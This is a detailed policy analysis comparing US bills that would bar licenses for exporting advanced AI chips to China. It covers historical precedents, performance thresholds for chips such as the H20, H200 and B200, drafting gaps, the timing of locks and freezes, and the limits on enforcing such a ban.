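The oil ban followed the Arab oil embargo of 1973–1974. Section 103 of the Energy Policy and Conservation Act, which President Ford signed on December 22, 1975, ordered the president to prohibit exports of American crude oil. The president could exempt exports found consistent with the national interest and the purposes of the act.

Later presidents used that power sparingly. Ronald Reagan allowed exports to Canada in 1985, and George H. W. Bush allowed small exports of heavy Californian crude in 1992. The executive had more effect through its treatment of refined products. In 1981 it lifted limits on exporting them, so companies could turn crude into gasoline or diesel and export as much as they liked. In 2014 Commerce told two companies that condensate, a very light oil, counted as a refined product after minimal processing, which let them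 export some of it without a change to the statute.

By then the shortage had eased. American crude production rose from about 5 million barrels a day in 2008 to 9.4 million in 2015 as companies learned to extract oil from shale. Producers wanted to sell abroad, but some refiners lobbied to keep the ban because it held down the price they paid for crude. Congress repealed the ban in a spending act signed on December 18, 2015, when it was almost 40 years old. Republicans got the repeal in a deal that also extended tax credits for wind and solar power. By 2019 the United States was exporting about 3 million barrels a day, more than six times as much as in 2015.

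Under the repeal, in section 101 of Division O of the spending act, federal officials may not "impose or enforce any restriction" on crude oil exports, with limited exceptions such as emergency controls lasting up to a year. The decision therefore did not return to the president. A Congress friendlier to chipmakers could likewise take away the executive's power to restrict chip exports.

The oil ban had a different purpose from the current chip bills. It was meant to keep a scarce material at home, so it applied to nearly every destination. Among chip proposals, it most resembles the GAIN AI Act, an earlier bill that would have made chipmakers serve American customers before exporting to China. A limit meant to hold back China's computing power would still serve its purpose if American chips were plentiful.

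### Which precedents fit a chip ban

The closest precedents for the chip bills are the two Cuba provisions that forbid licenses and the 2013 bar on satellite exports to China. Each names a destination, describes the forbidden transaction and stops officials from approving it, although the satellite bar allows a waiver. The SAFE Chips Act and the strictest part of the AI OVERWATCH Act take the same form. These precedents are good evidence that a statute can make a reluctant president deny licenses, but weaker evidence that a performance threshold will stay sensible, because none of them contains one. An advanced chip can become an ordinary one within a few years, so a chip threshold can become outdated in a way that a ban on vacations in Cuba does not.

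The 1999 satellite law is a poorer match for the chip bills, although Tiahrt and other opponents of the bills often cite it. Its licensing rules also applied to French and Canadian customers, which gave them a reason to avoid American parts. A ban on licenses for China does not make it harder for those customers to buy from Nvidia.

The satellite controls, however, left Chinese business to foreign competitors, since the main attraction of an ITAR-free satellite was access to China. For chips, the competitor is mostly Huawei, which lacks the manufacturing capacity to replace Nvidia quickly. *Decoupling in Strategic Technologies*, a study of satellite controls by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found that such controls work best when a few places dominate the supply chain. Advanced chips meet that condition, since TSMC makes nearly all of Nvidia's and AMD's.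 But the study also found that the satellite controls delayed rivals without stopping them, and lost much of their effect as the technology spread.

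## Choosing which chips the law covers

A chip ban is harder to write than a ban on tourist trips to Cuba because it has to describe a product by its performance, which the manufacturer can change. The SAFE Chips Act would ban licenses for almost any data center chip better than Nvidia's H20. The amended AI OVERWATCH Act would ban licenses for chips better than AMD's MI325X and for most new data center chips, but the Commerce Department could still license the H200.

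### The texts side by side

The Senate's SAFE Chips Act, S. 3374, dates from December 4, 2025. Two weeks later Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced H.R. 6875, the *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025). As introduced, the House bill would have let the Commerce Department license any covered chip after an initial freeze, if officials first sent certifications to Congress.

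In January 2026, the committee adopted Mast's substitute, which added a class of restricted chips that Commerce could not license. Mast said the substitute drew on "technical assistance" from the Trump administration (Roll Call, *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*, 2026). Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, said the restricted class would stop sales of Blackwell chips. In April, senators introduced S. 4456 (U.S. Senate, *AI OVERWATCH Act*, 2026). In June, Mast used the same thresholds in a proposed addition to the defense bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

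Meeks introduced H.R. 6879, the U.S. House of Representatives' *RESTRICT Act* (2025), on the same day Mast introduced his bill. It contains no performance thresholds and relies on the Commerce Control List to identify the chips it covers.

The table compares the four texts. A chip counts as over a limit if it meets or exceeds it. Bandwidths are in gigabytes per second.

| | SAFE Chips Act (S. 3374) | OVERWATCH as introduced (H.R. 6875) | OVERWATCH as amended (S. 4456, June House text) | RESTRICT Act (H.R. 6879) |
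|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory denial | All chips over the limits | Only during the initial freeze | Restricted chips; covered chips during the initial freeze | All chips in the definition |
| TPP and density | TPP 4,800; or 2,400 with density 1.6; or 1,600 with density 3.2 | Same as SAFE | Covered: same as SAFE. Restricted: TPP 21,000; or 1,600 with density 21; or the SAFE limits if first marketed after Jan. 1, 2026 | No numbers |
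| Memory bandwidth | 4,100 | 1,400 | Covered: 1,400. Restricted: no test | No numbers |
| Interconnect bandwidth | 1,100 | 1,100 | Covered: 1,100. Restricted: no test | No numbers |
| Both bandwidths together | 5,000 | 1,700 | Covered: 1,700. Restricted: no test | No numbers |
| Control list entries | 3A090, 4A090 and related entries | Same | Covered: same | 3A090, 4A090 and ".z" entries on Jan. 1, 2025 |
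| "Substantially similar" products | Yes | Yes | Covered only | Yes |
| Exclusions | Chips not designed or marketed for data centers | Same | Same, plus ordinary central processors | Same as SAFE |
| Countries | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea | Those four, Cuba, and Venezuela under Maduro | Those four, Cuba, and any other D:5 country the State Department designates | Every D:5 country |

As of December 4, 2026, negotiators had not released the final defense bill's text. Eastland reported that the OVERWATCH Act had gone through "minimal changes," so S. 4456 is the best available guide. However, a small change to one number could alter the results below.

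### What each test catches

The SAFE Chips Act merges the two tiers of 3A090 into one set of performance thresholds, which OVERWATCH also uses for covered chips. The thresholds cover any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. A chip between 2,400 and 4,800 is exempt only if its density is below 1.6, which requires more than 1,500 square millimeters of logic (2,400 ÷ 1.6). The largest die that a standard chip-printing machine can make in one exposure is 858 square millimeters. Few companies would spread a slow processor over two huge dies, so in practice the limit for data center chips is 2,400.

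A chip with a TPP between 1,600 and 2,400 is not covered if its density (TPP divided by die area in square millimeters) is below 3.2. This test targets small, efficient chips. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368 and falls below the density limit only because Nvidia makes it from the same large die as the H100, with much of the computing ability switched off. The same performance on a die smaller than 740 square millimeters (2,368 ÷ 3.2) would exceed the limit.

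The memory test targets chips that run finished models quickly, and the interconnect test targets chips that work well in large groups. The combined test covers chips designed to stay just under both limits. For example, a chip with 1,300 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth and 1,000 of interconnect bandwidth would fall below OVERWATCH's separate limits, but its total of 2,300 exceeds the combined limit of 1,700.

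The bandwidth numbers in both bills are older than the bills themselves. OVERWATCH's 1,400, 1,100 and 1,700 appeared in September 2025 in the Congressional Record's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025). The SAFE numbers resemble those in the No Advanced Chips for the CCP Act, which Representatives Raja Krishnamoorthi and Ami Bera introduced on August 22, 2025, according to South Asian Herald's *Reps. Krishnamoorthi and Bera Introduce Bill to Block Advanced AI Chip Exports* (2025). The Office of Rep. Ami Bera's *Rep. Bera Introduces Legislation to Require Congressional Approval* gives that bill's limits as 4,100 for memory, 1,100 for interconnect and 5,100 for the two combined. The SAFE Chips Act lowered the combined limit to 5,000, a change that could decide whether the H20 is legal.

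None of the bills defines the bandwidth terms. OVERWATCH, like the SAFE Chips Act, sets fixed formulas for TPP and density, but officials applying it would probably use the bandwidth definitions in the January 2026 rule, which Commerce can rewrite.

### Six chips under both bills

These figures use the manufacturers' dense speeds. The die areas of the MI325X and the Blackwell chips are estimates. Nvidia has published no specifications for the B30A. Press reports in 2025 described it as a Blackwell chip for China with one die instead of two, so its figures in the table are based on half of a B200.

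| Chip | TPP | Density | Memory bandwidth | Interconnect bandwidth | SAFE Chips Act | Amended OVERWATCH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 4,000 | 1,028 | Depends on a definition | Covered |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 4,800 | 1,028 | Denied | Covered |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | About 8.7 | 6,000 | About 1,024 | Denied | Covered |
| Nvidia B200 | About 36,000 | About 22.5 | 8,000 | About 1,930 | Denied | Restricted |
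| Nvidia B30A (assumed) | About 18,000 | About 22.5 | About 4,000 | Unknown | Denied | Restricted |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 (gaming) | 6,704 | 8.9 | 1,792 | 128 | Excluded | Excluded |

The H20 performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368 (296 × 8), just under 2,400. Its memory bandwidth of about 4,000 is just under the SAFE limit of 4,100, and its interconnect bandwidth of 1,028 is under 1,100. The sponsors evidently set the limits so that the H20 would fall just below them. Bloomberg Government's *Senators Seek to Block Nvidia From Selling Top AI Chips to China* (2025) described the bill as covering anything more powerful than the chips already approved for export, including chips from AMD and Google.

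The combined limit may upset that plan. The H20 has the same two links as the H200, and adding both to its memory bandwidth gives 5,028, just over the limit of 5,000. Counting only the chip-to-chip link, at 900, gives 4,900. The January 2026 rule counts both, so under its definition the SAFE Chips Act would ban the H20. The senators introduced their bill six weeks before that rule came out and may not have expected this. Krishnamoorthi and Bera's limit of 5,100 would allow the H20 under either count. If the sponsors want to allow the chip, they should return to that limit. If they want to ban it, a memory bandwidth limit of 4,000 would do so openly.

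OVERWATCH covers the H20 because the chip's memory bandwidth is nearly three times the limit of 1,400 GB/s. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025) noted that the draft would subject any processor at or above the H20's level to congressional oversight.

The **H200** exceeds the SAFE limits on both TPP and memory bandwidth. Under OVERWATCH it is only a covered chip, because its TPP is well below 21,000 and its density of 19.4 is slightly below the restricted level of 21.

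AMD's MI325X performs 2,614.9 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of 20,919, just under OVERWATCH's restricted level. That level matches the limit in the January 2026 rule, and w.media's *The House Foreign Affairs Committee advances the AI Overwatch Act* says the bill codifies security provisions from that rule. But the bill omits the rule's memory limit of 6,500.

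Whether the MI325X is restricted also depends on how officials measure area. AMD stacks eight computing dies, about 920 square millimeters in total, on four larger dies that move data. The formula counts all twelve dies, about 2,400 square millimeters, which gives a density of 8.7. If it counted only the computing dies, the density would be 22.7 and the chip would be restricted. The bill freezes the formula, so Commerce could not restrict the chip by counting area differently.

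The B200's TPP of about 36,000 is far over the 21,000 threshold. A B30A with half that TPP, 18,000, would be under it, which seems to be why the restricted class also has a density test. On a die of about 800 square millimeters, a TPP of 18,000 gives a density of 22.5. To get below 21, Nvidia would need a die larger than 857 square millimeters, and the most a standard machine can print at once is 858. The B30A could also be faster than this, since the reports compared it with the B300, an improved Blackwell that performs about 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second. The B300's TPP is therefore 60,000, and a chip with half that, 30,000, would be restricted on speed alone.

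The RTX 5090, a gaming card, performs 838 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 6,704. It exceeds SAFE's speed limits and OVERWATCH's limits for covered chips, and both bills exclude it only because it is not meant for data centers.

### New chips and old chips

If the only TPP limit were 21,000, Nvidia could design a new chip for China with a TPP of 20,900 and enough silicon to keep its density below 21. The amended OVERWATCH Act prevents this by applying lower limits to any data center chip "first marketed for sale after January 1, 2026." A new chip is restricted at a TPP of 4,800, or at 2,400 or 1,600 if its density is high enough.

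Commerce would therefore have to refuse licenses for a chip launched in 2027 with a TPP of 5,000, but could license the MI325X, which is four times as fast. The rule makes more sense as a way to close the list of products than as a way to rank chips by danger. China may be able to buy some chips designed before 2026, but American companies cannot develop better-suited replacements for that market. As Nvidia and AMD stop making the older chips, fewer fast ones will be eligible, and the effective limit will fall toward 2,400 without any action by Commerce. The SAFE Chips Act does not need a date because its limits are already that low.

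The weak point is the word "marketed," which OVERWATCH does not define. Companies often announce chips a year or more before they ship them, and sometimes show them privately to a few customers. Nvidia could argue that it had offered a product like the B30A to Chinese buyers in 2025.

Variants of an existing chip are harder to date. Nvidia built the H100, H200 and H20 from the same basic die and changed the memory or switched off parts of the processor. If it released another version in 2027, it could claim that the integrated circuit had been on sale since 2022. Commerce might reply that a new product name and new performance make it a new chip. Congress could settle this by treating every model with changed specifications as new, dating each one from its first public offer for sale, and making the exporter prove that date.

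### A slow chip with fast memory

The date rule's lower limits for new chips apply to TPP and density but not bandwidth, so they would not cover the hypothetical chip with the H200's memory, a TPP of only 2,300 and a density of about 2.8.

The SAFE Chips Act would ban the export of a chip with 4,800 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth, because that is over its threshold of 4,100. Under S. 4456, the same bandwidth would make it a covered chip. It would not be a restricted chip if its total processing performance (TPP) were below 2,400 and its performance density below 3.2, even if it first went on sale in 2027. Commerce could then license it after the certifications to Congress.

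Doubling the memory bandwidth to 9,600 would still leave the chip outside the flat ban. Reading the parameters of a 70-billion-parameter model would take about 7.3 milliseconds per token, half as long as on the H200, so the chip would produce text for a single user almost twice as fast. It would not fully substitute for the H200, because it would be much worse for training and worse at serving many users at once. But the H20 was a chip of this kind, and Nvidia was able to sell it.

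Adding a memory bandwidth limit to the rule for new chips would close the gap. A limit of 4,100, taken from the SAFE Chips Act, would restrict the hypothetical chip without affecting the H200, which predates 2026. The sponsors may have left bandwidth out deliberately to let Commerce approve some weaker processors. In that case, only the certifications would restrict inference chips.

### Products not meant for data centers

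All four texts cover only chips "designed or marketed" for data centers. Without that limit, Congress would also be regulating gaming cards and personal workstations. The GAIN AI Act had no such limit, so its rules on serving American customers first would have applied to the RTX 5090.

The bills' exclusion for gaming cards is broader than the one in current rules, which exempt these cards only if their total processing performance (TPP) is below 4,800. The RTX 5090 is over that limit and needs a license for China today. Nvidia sells a slower version there, the RTX 5090 D, with a TPP of about 4,750. A later version has a memory bandwidth of 1,344 gigabytes per second, just under OVERWATCH's threshold of 1,400. SAFE and OVERWATCH would leave the current control on gaming cards in place, but a president could still drop it, however fast the cards become.

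The exclusion for products neither designed nor marketed for data centers also depends on what the seller does, even though the danger comes from how the buyer uses them. The Chinese internet companies that ordered millions of RTX Pro 5500 cards did not want them for office desktops, but Nvidia could say that it designed and advertised the card for workstations. Officials could reply that negotiating an order of that size with a cloud company counts as marketing the card for data centers. An administration that wanted the sales to continue would accept Nvidia's argument.

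Two changes would make the exclusion harder to exploit. Congress could copy the ceiling of 4,800 from the current rules, which would bring the fastest cards under the law. It could also withdraw the exclusion when the exporter knows the buyer will install the chips in a data center. That would also bring in slower cards ordered in bulk if they exceeded one of the bill's other limits, but exporters would have to find out more about their customers.

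The amended OVERWATCH Act also excludes central processing units, the general-purpose chips that run most servers. The bandwidth limits might otherwise have covered them unintentionally. A server processor can move about 1,024 gigabytes per second through 128 lanes of the current standard connection, and about 614 more through 12 channels of ordinary fast memory. The total of 1,638 is close to the combined limit of 1,700, and faster memory would push it over. The exclusion does not apply to graphics processors "or similar products," so a company could not avoid the limits by calling an AI accelerator a central processor.

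### "Substantially similar" chips

SAFE and OVERWATCH also cover products that are "functionally equivalent or substantially similar" to those listed under 3A090 or 4A090. This lets officials cover a chip designed to fall just under a limit. SAFE requires them to deny a license for such a chip, while the OVERWATCH clause only makes the chip covered, and that bill's flat ban depends entirely on the numerical thresholds.

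The SAFE Chips Act's clause on substantially similar chips leaves unclear how similar a chip must be. The H20 uses the same die as the H100 and has faster memory, but its TPP is less than one-sixth as high. If those chips are substantially similar, the Act bans the H20 after all, and its carefully chosen thresholds mean little. Courts usually avoid readings that make other parts of a statute pointless, so the clause probably covers near copies of controlled chips but not every weaker chip from the same family. A strict administration could still apply it more broadly, and a lenient one could ignore it, so it should not substitute for a missing numerical threshold.

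The wording may matter more for servers. OVERWATCH expressly includes any product that contains a covered or restricted chip. The SAFE definition includes computers that are on the control list or resemble those that are, but its separate performance limits apply only to an "integrated circuit." Those limits would cover a hypothetical chip with slow processing and fast memory, but an exporter could argue that they do not cover a server full of such chips, since neither the chip nor the server is on the control list. Commerce created entry 4A090 to prevent exporters from avoiding chip controls this way, and adding "or a product containing such a circuit" to the SAFE definition would do the same.

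### Meeks's bill without numbers

The RESTRICT Act uses the control list as of January 1, 2025, instead of setting its own thresholds. The H200, MI325X and B200 exceeded the 3A090 limits then, so Commerce would have to refuse licenses for all three. The H20 was not covered, because 3A090 had no memory test and the April 2025 letter to Nvidia came after that date. Officials could ban the H20 only by calling it substantially similar to a listed chip.

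This approach spares Congress the technical work and keeps definitions that exporters already know, but it also keeps the old list's failure to account for memory. The bill covers chips "classified under" the listed entries on that date in January 2025, when a chip launched in 2026 had no classification. The sensible reading is that the old criteria apply to new chips, but the bill should say so. Otherwise, coverage of many new chips will depend on the similarity clause.

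The RESTRICT Act covers the most countries of any of the bills. It would ban licenses for every country that was in Country Group D:5 as of January 2025, plus Hong Kong and Macau. For the rest of Country Group D, which includes Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, it would require a license but not mandate denial. Approved American companies could ship to this second group without a license if they kept ownership and control of the chips.

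### Chinese companies outside China

All the bills cover buyers anywhere whose ultimate parent is headquartered in a listed country, because a ban on shipments to China alone would miss Chinese-owned data centers in places such as Malaysia and Singapore. Headquarters is a better test than place of incorporation, since Alibaba and Tencent are both incorporated in the Cayman Islands. But a company could avoid this test by moving its headquarters to Singapore. None of the bills defines "ultimate parent," so an evenly split joint venture would also be hard to classify.

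The three bills treat American companies operating in China differently. The SAFE Chips Act bans every shipment of a listed chip into China, whoever owns the buyer. OVERWATCH covers any entity "located" there, which includes an American company's Chinese subsidiary, but it is less clear whether it covers a data center that the parent owns directly. The RESTRICT Act requires Commerce to deny licenses only for entities "primarily located" or based in a country of concern. An American cloud company could argue that it is primarily located in the United States, and Commerce would then have discretion over the license.

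These ownership tests do not cover renting. A Malaysian company that buys B200s and rents them to ByteDance is not Chinese, so none of the four texts would order Commerce to refuse it a license. The November 2026 rule requires licenses for many such arrangements. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) points out that an operator may also need a license to start serving a Chinese company with chips it already has. But the rule is only a regulation, so Commerce can repeal it.

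OVERWATCH would let "trusted" American companies send covered chips to most countries without the usual licenses, provided they kept control of the chips and kept at least half of their computing power in the United States. Tom's Hardware's *Congress wants veto power over Trump administration for AI chip exports* describes this as exporting AI capability as a service while Americans keep the processors. Whether Chinese customers could use that service would depend on the remote access standards that Commerce wrote for trusted companies. Eastland reported that the version bound for the defense bill also had provisions, backed by Senator Dave McCormick, to keep Chinese AI companies from remotely using advanced chips in overseas data centers.

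## Writing the denial and setting how long it lasts

The SAFE Chips Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act both require the Commerce Department to deny export licenses for the chips they cover. As introduced in the Senate, neither bill sets an end date for its ban. The 30- and 24-month periods in those texts are how long Commerce must wait before it may change the thresholds. The 18-month period in the version bound for the defense bill is probably also a waiting period, but negotiators had not released the final text by December 4, 2026.

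Both bills rely on the executive branch to carry out a ban that the president may come to dislike. The wording matters even more because US export law gives outsiders little chance of enforcing the ban in court.

### Require a license, then refuse it

The core sentence of the U.S. Senate's SAFE Chips Act directs the Secretary of Commerce, from the day of enactment, to require a license for every listed chip going to a foreign adversary country or to a company based in one, and to deny every application. The bill has no waiver, certification or exception for small orders. An official only has to check whether the chip and the buyer fit the definitions.

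Requiring a license that nobody can get lets the ban use existing penalties. Exporting without a required license violates ECRA, which allows up to 20 years in prison for willful violations and civil fines of up to twice the value of the sale. A company that shipped $1 billion worth of H200s without a license could owe $2 billion in civil fines.

The SAFE Chips Act would not cancel licenses that Commerce has already issued. That hardly mattered when senators introduced the bill on December 4, 2025, four days before Trump announced the H200 sales. Washington has since cleared ten Chinese companies to buy the chip, and BIS licenses normally last four years, so a license from mid-2026 could stay valid until mid-2030. BIS could revoke it, but the bill would not require that. If senators reintroduce the bill, they should add a cancellation clause.

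Another possible gap is the license exception, a standing permission to export without applying for a license. In 2023 BIS created one that let companies send some gaming chips and weaker data center chips to China after notifying the bureau. A future administration could create another for the H200 and argue that it was still "requiring" a license while excusing certain exporters. A court would probably reject that argument if it ever heard the case. OVERWATCH forbids "general" licenses, which closes much of the gap, but BIS usually calls these standing permissions exceptions, so a careful draft would name both.

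### What OVERWATCH would do on the first day

The U.S. Senate's S. 4456, the version of OVERWATCH that senators introduced in April 2026, splits the job into several orders. On enactment, for buyers in or based in a country of concern:

- Commerce must require a license for every covered or restricted chip.
- Commerce must deny every license for a restricted chip, such as a Blackwell, with no end date.
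- All existing licenses for covered chips, such as the H200, end.
- Commerce must deny every new application for a covered chip within one business day, until 14 days after a national AI strategy reaches Congress.

The cancellation would take away the ten Chinese companies' H200 licenses. Unlike many BIS rule changes, it makes no exception for goods already in transit. If about 600,000 H200s are waiting in Hong Kong, the cancellation could strand them there. The bill treats Hong Kong as part of China and covers transfers to a new user within a country, so anyone who wanted to pass the chips to a new user on the mainland would need a new license, which Commerce would have to refuse during the freeze. American officials cannot physically stop shipments within China, so they would have to rely on the threat of penalties and on whatever control Nvidia still has over the chips.

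The American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy is the document that ends the freeze. Commerce would write it with the Departments of Defense, Energy and State and the White House science office, in coordination with the Director of National Intelligence. It has to cover how the United States can win the AI race, what would follow if China won, and how American chips would affect China's military and surveillance capabilities, and to estimate China's chip production in fiscal years 2026 and 2027.

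Commerce must determine whether China would stop or reduce its efforts to make its own AI chips if it could buy American ones, a question central to David Sacks's case for the H200 sales. A finding that China would not do so would weaken that case but would not prevent the sales. The freeze ends 14 days after Commerce submits the strategy, whatever it concludes, and Congress does not have to approve the strategy.

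### Licensing an H200 after the freeze

Once the freeze ends, Commerce could license covered chips again, one application at a time. At least 30 days before approving a license, BIS would have to send two congressional committees the application, the proposed license and supporting analysis. The wait is 60 days for anything submitted between July 10 and September 7, when members are often away. BIS would also have to certify that:

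- there are verifiable, enforceable ways to ensure that the buyer has not supported the country's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities, even indirectly, and will not do so
- the sale will not hurt the US defense industry or Americans' supply of the chips and their main components
- the sale will not hurt the US lead over that country in total installed computing power
- the sale will not hurt US national security.

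The U.S. House's June text also provides for a joint resolution of disapproval during the 30 days, but S. 4456 as introduced does not.

Read literally, the certification about computing power is close to a ban. Every H200 installed in China narrows the American lead a little, so an official could honestly sign it only by ignoring small effects. An official would also find it hard to give the certification about military support for a company such as Tencent, which is listed as a Chinese military company.

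But Commerce would write these certifications itself, and nobody else would have to approve them, so an administration that wanted the sale could sign all four. The reports that presidents wrote to raise the old computer speed limit worked the same way, and GAO's criticism of them did not stop any of the increases.

The certifications may also have become easier since April. The Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) describes certifications covering US chip supply and foundry capacity, existing limits on users and uses, and remote access by unauthorized parties. These resemble the conditions exporters already have to meet under the January 2026 rule. The press release does not mention the lead in computing power, the cancellation of licenses or the freeze, though some or all of these may have survived. If they did not, the new process would mostly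 give Congress advance notice of sales that Commerce could already approve.

### What lasts 30, 24 or 18 months

The SAFE Chips Act sets no end date for its ban. Thirty months after enactment, the Secretary may start to modify the technical definition of an advanced chip, but if no Secretary ever does, Commerce must keep denying licenses for the same chips. Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026) described the bill as extending existing restrictions "for more than two years," which could wrongly suggest that the ban would then lapse.

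S. 4456 has a similar 24-month lock, but the 24 months are counted from when Commerce submits the AI strategy. The bill sets no deadline for that submission, so the lock could end much later than two years after enactment. The denial of restricted chips begins at once and has no end date.

It is less clear whether the defense bill's version sets a lock or a ban that expires. *Tech* (2026), a news item reposted by the Office of Senator Jim Banks, described it as shortening "the ban" on the most advanced chips from two years to 18 months. S. 4456 contains no two-year ban, only the two-year lock, so the reporter may have called the lock a ban. Banks's office wrote that the bill affirms Trump's policy of prohibiting these exports and "extends it for 18 months," which sounds more like a ban that expires. Eastland wrote that it would block sales "for at least 18 months," which fits a lock better,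 because the ban would continue after that unless Commerce changed it.

A shorter lock is the most likely explanation. Eastland's sources described the changes to the bills as minimal, and replacing 24 with 18 in an existing clause would be a very small change. But those sources may have been describing changes since the summer, when the bill already included the 18-month period, so an expiry date remains a real possibility.

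Once the text is published, the quickest way to tell what the 18-month period limits is to see where it appears. If "18 months" is in the paragraph on updating technical parameters, those parameters can't be changed during that time, but if it is in the order to deny licenses or in a separate termination clause, the ban ends after 18 months. Readers will also need to check which event starts the period.

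The difference between a lock and an expiry date matters most once the period ends. After a lock, Blackwells stay banned until officials change the threshold through the steps the law requires. A ban with an expiry date ends without any action by officials, and Commerce's own rules apply again. In December 2026 those rules still set a presumption of denial for Blackwells going to China.

### The calendar against the president's term

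Suppose Trump signs one of these bills on December 31, 2026, 24 months and 20 days before the presidential term ends on January 20, 2029. Under every version, Commerce would have to start denying Blackwell licenses on the day of signing. The table shows what happens after that. For S. 4456, the dates in the second column are the earliest possible. They are based on a company applying for an H200 license on the day the freeze ends and Commerce sending its certifications the same day.

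| Version | First new H200 license | Thresholds can change | Compared with the end of the term |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE Chips Act | Only after a threshold change | June 30, 2029 | 5 months after |
| S. 4456, strategy sent Jan. 31, 2027 | March 16, 2027 | Jan. 31, 2029 | 11 days after |
| S. 4456, strategy sent Dec. 31, 2027 | Feb. 13, 2028 | Dec. 31, 2029 | 11 months after |
| S. 4456, strategy never sent | Never | Never | Not applicable |
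| Defense bill, if the 18 months is a lock that starts with a strategy sent Jan. 31, 2027 | March 16, 2027, if the freeze is still in the bill | July 31, 2028 | Nearly 6 months before |
| Defense bill, if the 18 months is a lock that starts at enactment | Unknown | June 30, 2028 | Nearly 7 months before |
| Defense bill, if the ban expires after 18 months | Unknown | The ban ends June 30, 2028 | Nearly 7 months before |

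The SAFE Chips Act would prevent Trump from changing the thresholds for the rest of his term. The next president would have to wait about five months to change them.

Under S. 4456, whether the Trump administration could change the thresholds depends on how quickly Commerce writes its strategy. To gain that power before Trump leaves office, Commerce would have to send the strategy by about January 20, 2027, less than three weeks after enactment. That is tight but possible, since officials could start drafting before the bill passes and the bill sets no quality standard for the strategy. Even then, the administration would have at most 20 days to use the power.

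If the lock lasts 18 months and starts when Commerce sends the strategy, Commerce could send it as late as July 20, 2027 and still unlock the thresholds within the president's term. A 24-month lock would almost certainly have outlasted this president, so cutting six months means the same administration could loosen the limit.

The missing deadline also creates odd incentives. An administration that wants to sell H200s has good reason to send a thin strategy in the first week, because that ends the freeze and starts the lock. One that opposes the sales could never send a strategy, which would turn the temporary freeze into a permanent ban on H200s but also prevent Commerce from ever using the bill's procedure to correct a mistake in the definitions. Congress could remove both incentives by counting the lock from enactment and giving the freeze a fixed length.

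### Loosening the limit without changing the law

Reclassifying a chip would achieve little, because both bills also set numerical limits that use fixed formulas and apply whatever the chip's classification. Officials could not drop China from the list of countries either, because S. 4456 names it and the SAFE Chips Act takes its list from another statute.

The SAFE Chips Act's numerical limits do not mention servers. The bill also does not freeze the control list, so Commerce could remove servers from entry 4A090, and an exporter could then argue that a server full of H200s was no longer covered. The bill's clause on similar products might still cover the server, but Commerce would decide what counts as similar. The wording of OVERWATCH prevents this workaround.

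The exclusion for equipment not meant for data centers gives officials more discretion. In both bills, it extends to a "product containing" a listed chip. Nvidia's DGX Station is a desk-side computer built around a Blackwell chip of the same generation as the B300. Because Nvidia designs and markets the computer for offices, a lenient official could exclude it, even though its chip is far above the restricted level. A stricter official would answer that exporting the computer also exports the chip, which belongs to a data center family. The text supports either reading, but Congress could settle the matter by limiting the exclusion to products in which every chip is also outside the data center market.

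A president could also decline to enforce the law. Congress ordered TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's American business by January 19, 2025, or lose its place in American app stores, and the Supreme Court upheld the law. On January 20 Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it for 75 days, then repeatedly extended the pause. The attorney general assured Apple and Google in writing that they would face no liability, and they carried the app for most of the year before a sale closed in January 2026. The TikTok case is a closer precedent than the AI Diffusion Rule, which the administration also stopped enforcing, because that rule was a regulation rather than a statute.

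Nvidia would take a risk by relying on a similar promise. The government generally has five years to bring an export case, so the next administration could still seek fines for sales made in 2027 or 2028. But the TikTok law also threatened ruinous fines, and Apple and Google accepted the assurances. A promise would also be hard to keep secret for long. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that lawmakers have already promised oversight of Nvidia and chip exports. Committees can subpoena documents and embarrass officials, but they can't prosecute an exporter.

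### Signing statements

When presidents sign a bill, they sometimes issue a statement objecting to parts of it on constitutional grounds. The statement doesn't change the law, but it tells officials how the president wants them to read it. In 2002 George W. Bush signed a bill that let Americans born in Jerusalem list Israel as their birthplace in their passports, but said in his signing statement that this interfered with the president's powers. The State Department never carried out the provision, and in 2015 the Supreme Court agreed with the executive in *Zivotofsky v. Kerry*.

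A president who tried this with a chip ban would have a weaker case, because the Constitution gives Congress power over foreign commerce. Ignoring the 30-day notice to Congress would be easier to defend than ignoring the ban itself, since presidents often claim that national security requires them to act quickly or in secret. In December 2013 Barack Obama signed a defense bill that required 30 days' notice before transfers of prisoners from Guantánamo Bay, and issued a statement objecting to the requirement. In May 2014 his administration exchanged five prisoners for an American soldier, Bowe Bergdahl, without giving the required notice. GAO concluded that the Pentagon had broken the law, including a ban on using appropriated money for such transfers, but nobody was prosecuted.

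A sale of chips to Alibaba would be much harder to defend as an emergency than a prisoner exchange. But the Bergdahl case shows that an administration faces few consequences when it skips a notice requirement and completes the deal.

### Who could take Commerce to court

People who think a federal agency has broken the law usually sue under the Administrative Procedure Act. Section 1762 of ECRA exempts most export control decisions from that act's provisions on court review. Both bills would add their new section to the same part of ECRA, so the exemption would cover the chip ban. Neither bill gives anyone a separate right to sue.

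Courts can still hear constitutional claims, and in rare cases they will stop an agency that plainly exceeds its powers. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company challenged its place on the Entity List. The federal appeals court in Washington ruled that, because ordinary judicial review was unavailable, the company had to show that Commerce had violated a clear and mandatory prohibition, which it could not do. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court stressed that such claims seldom succeed and compared them to "a Hail Mary pass."

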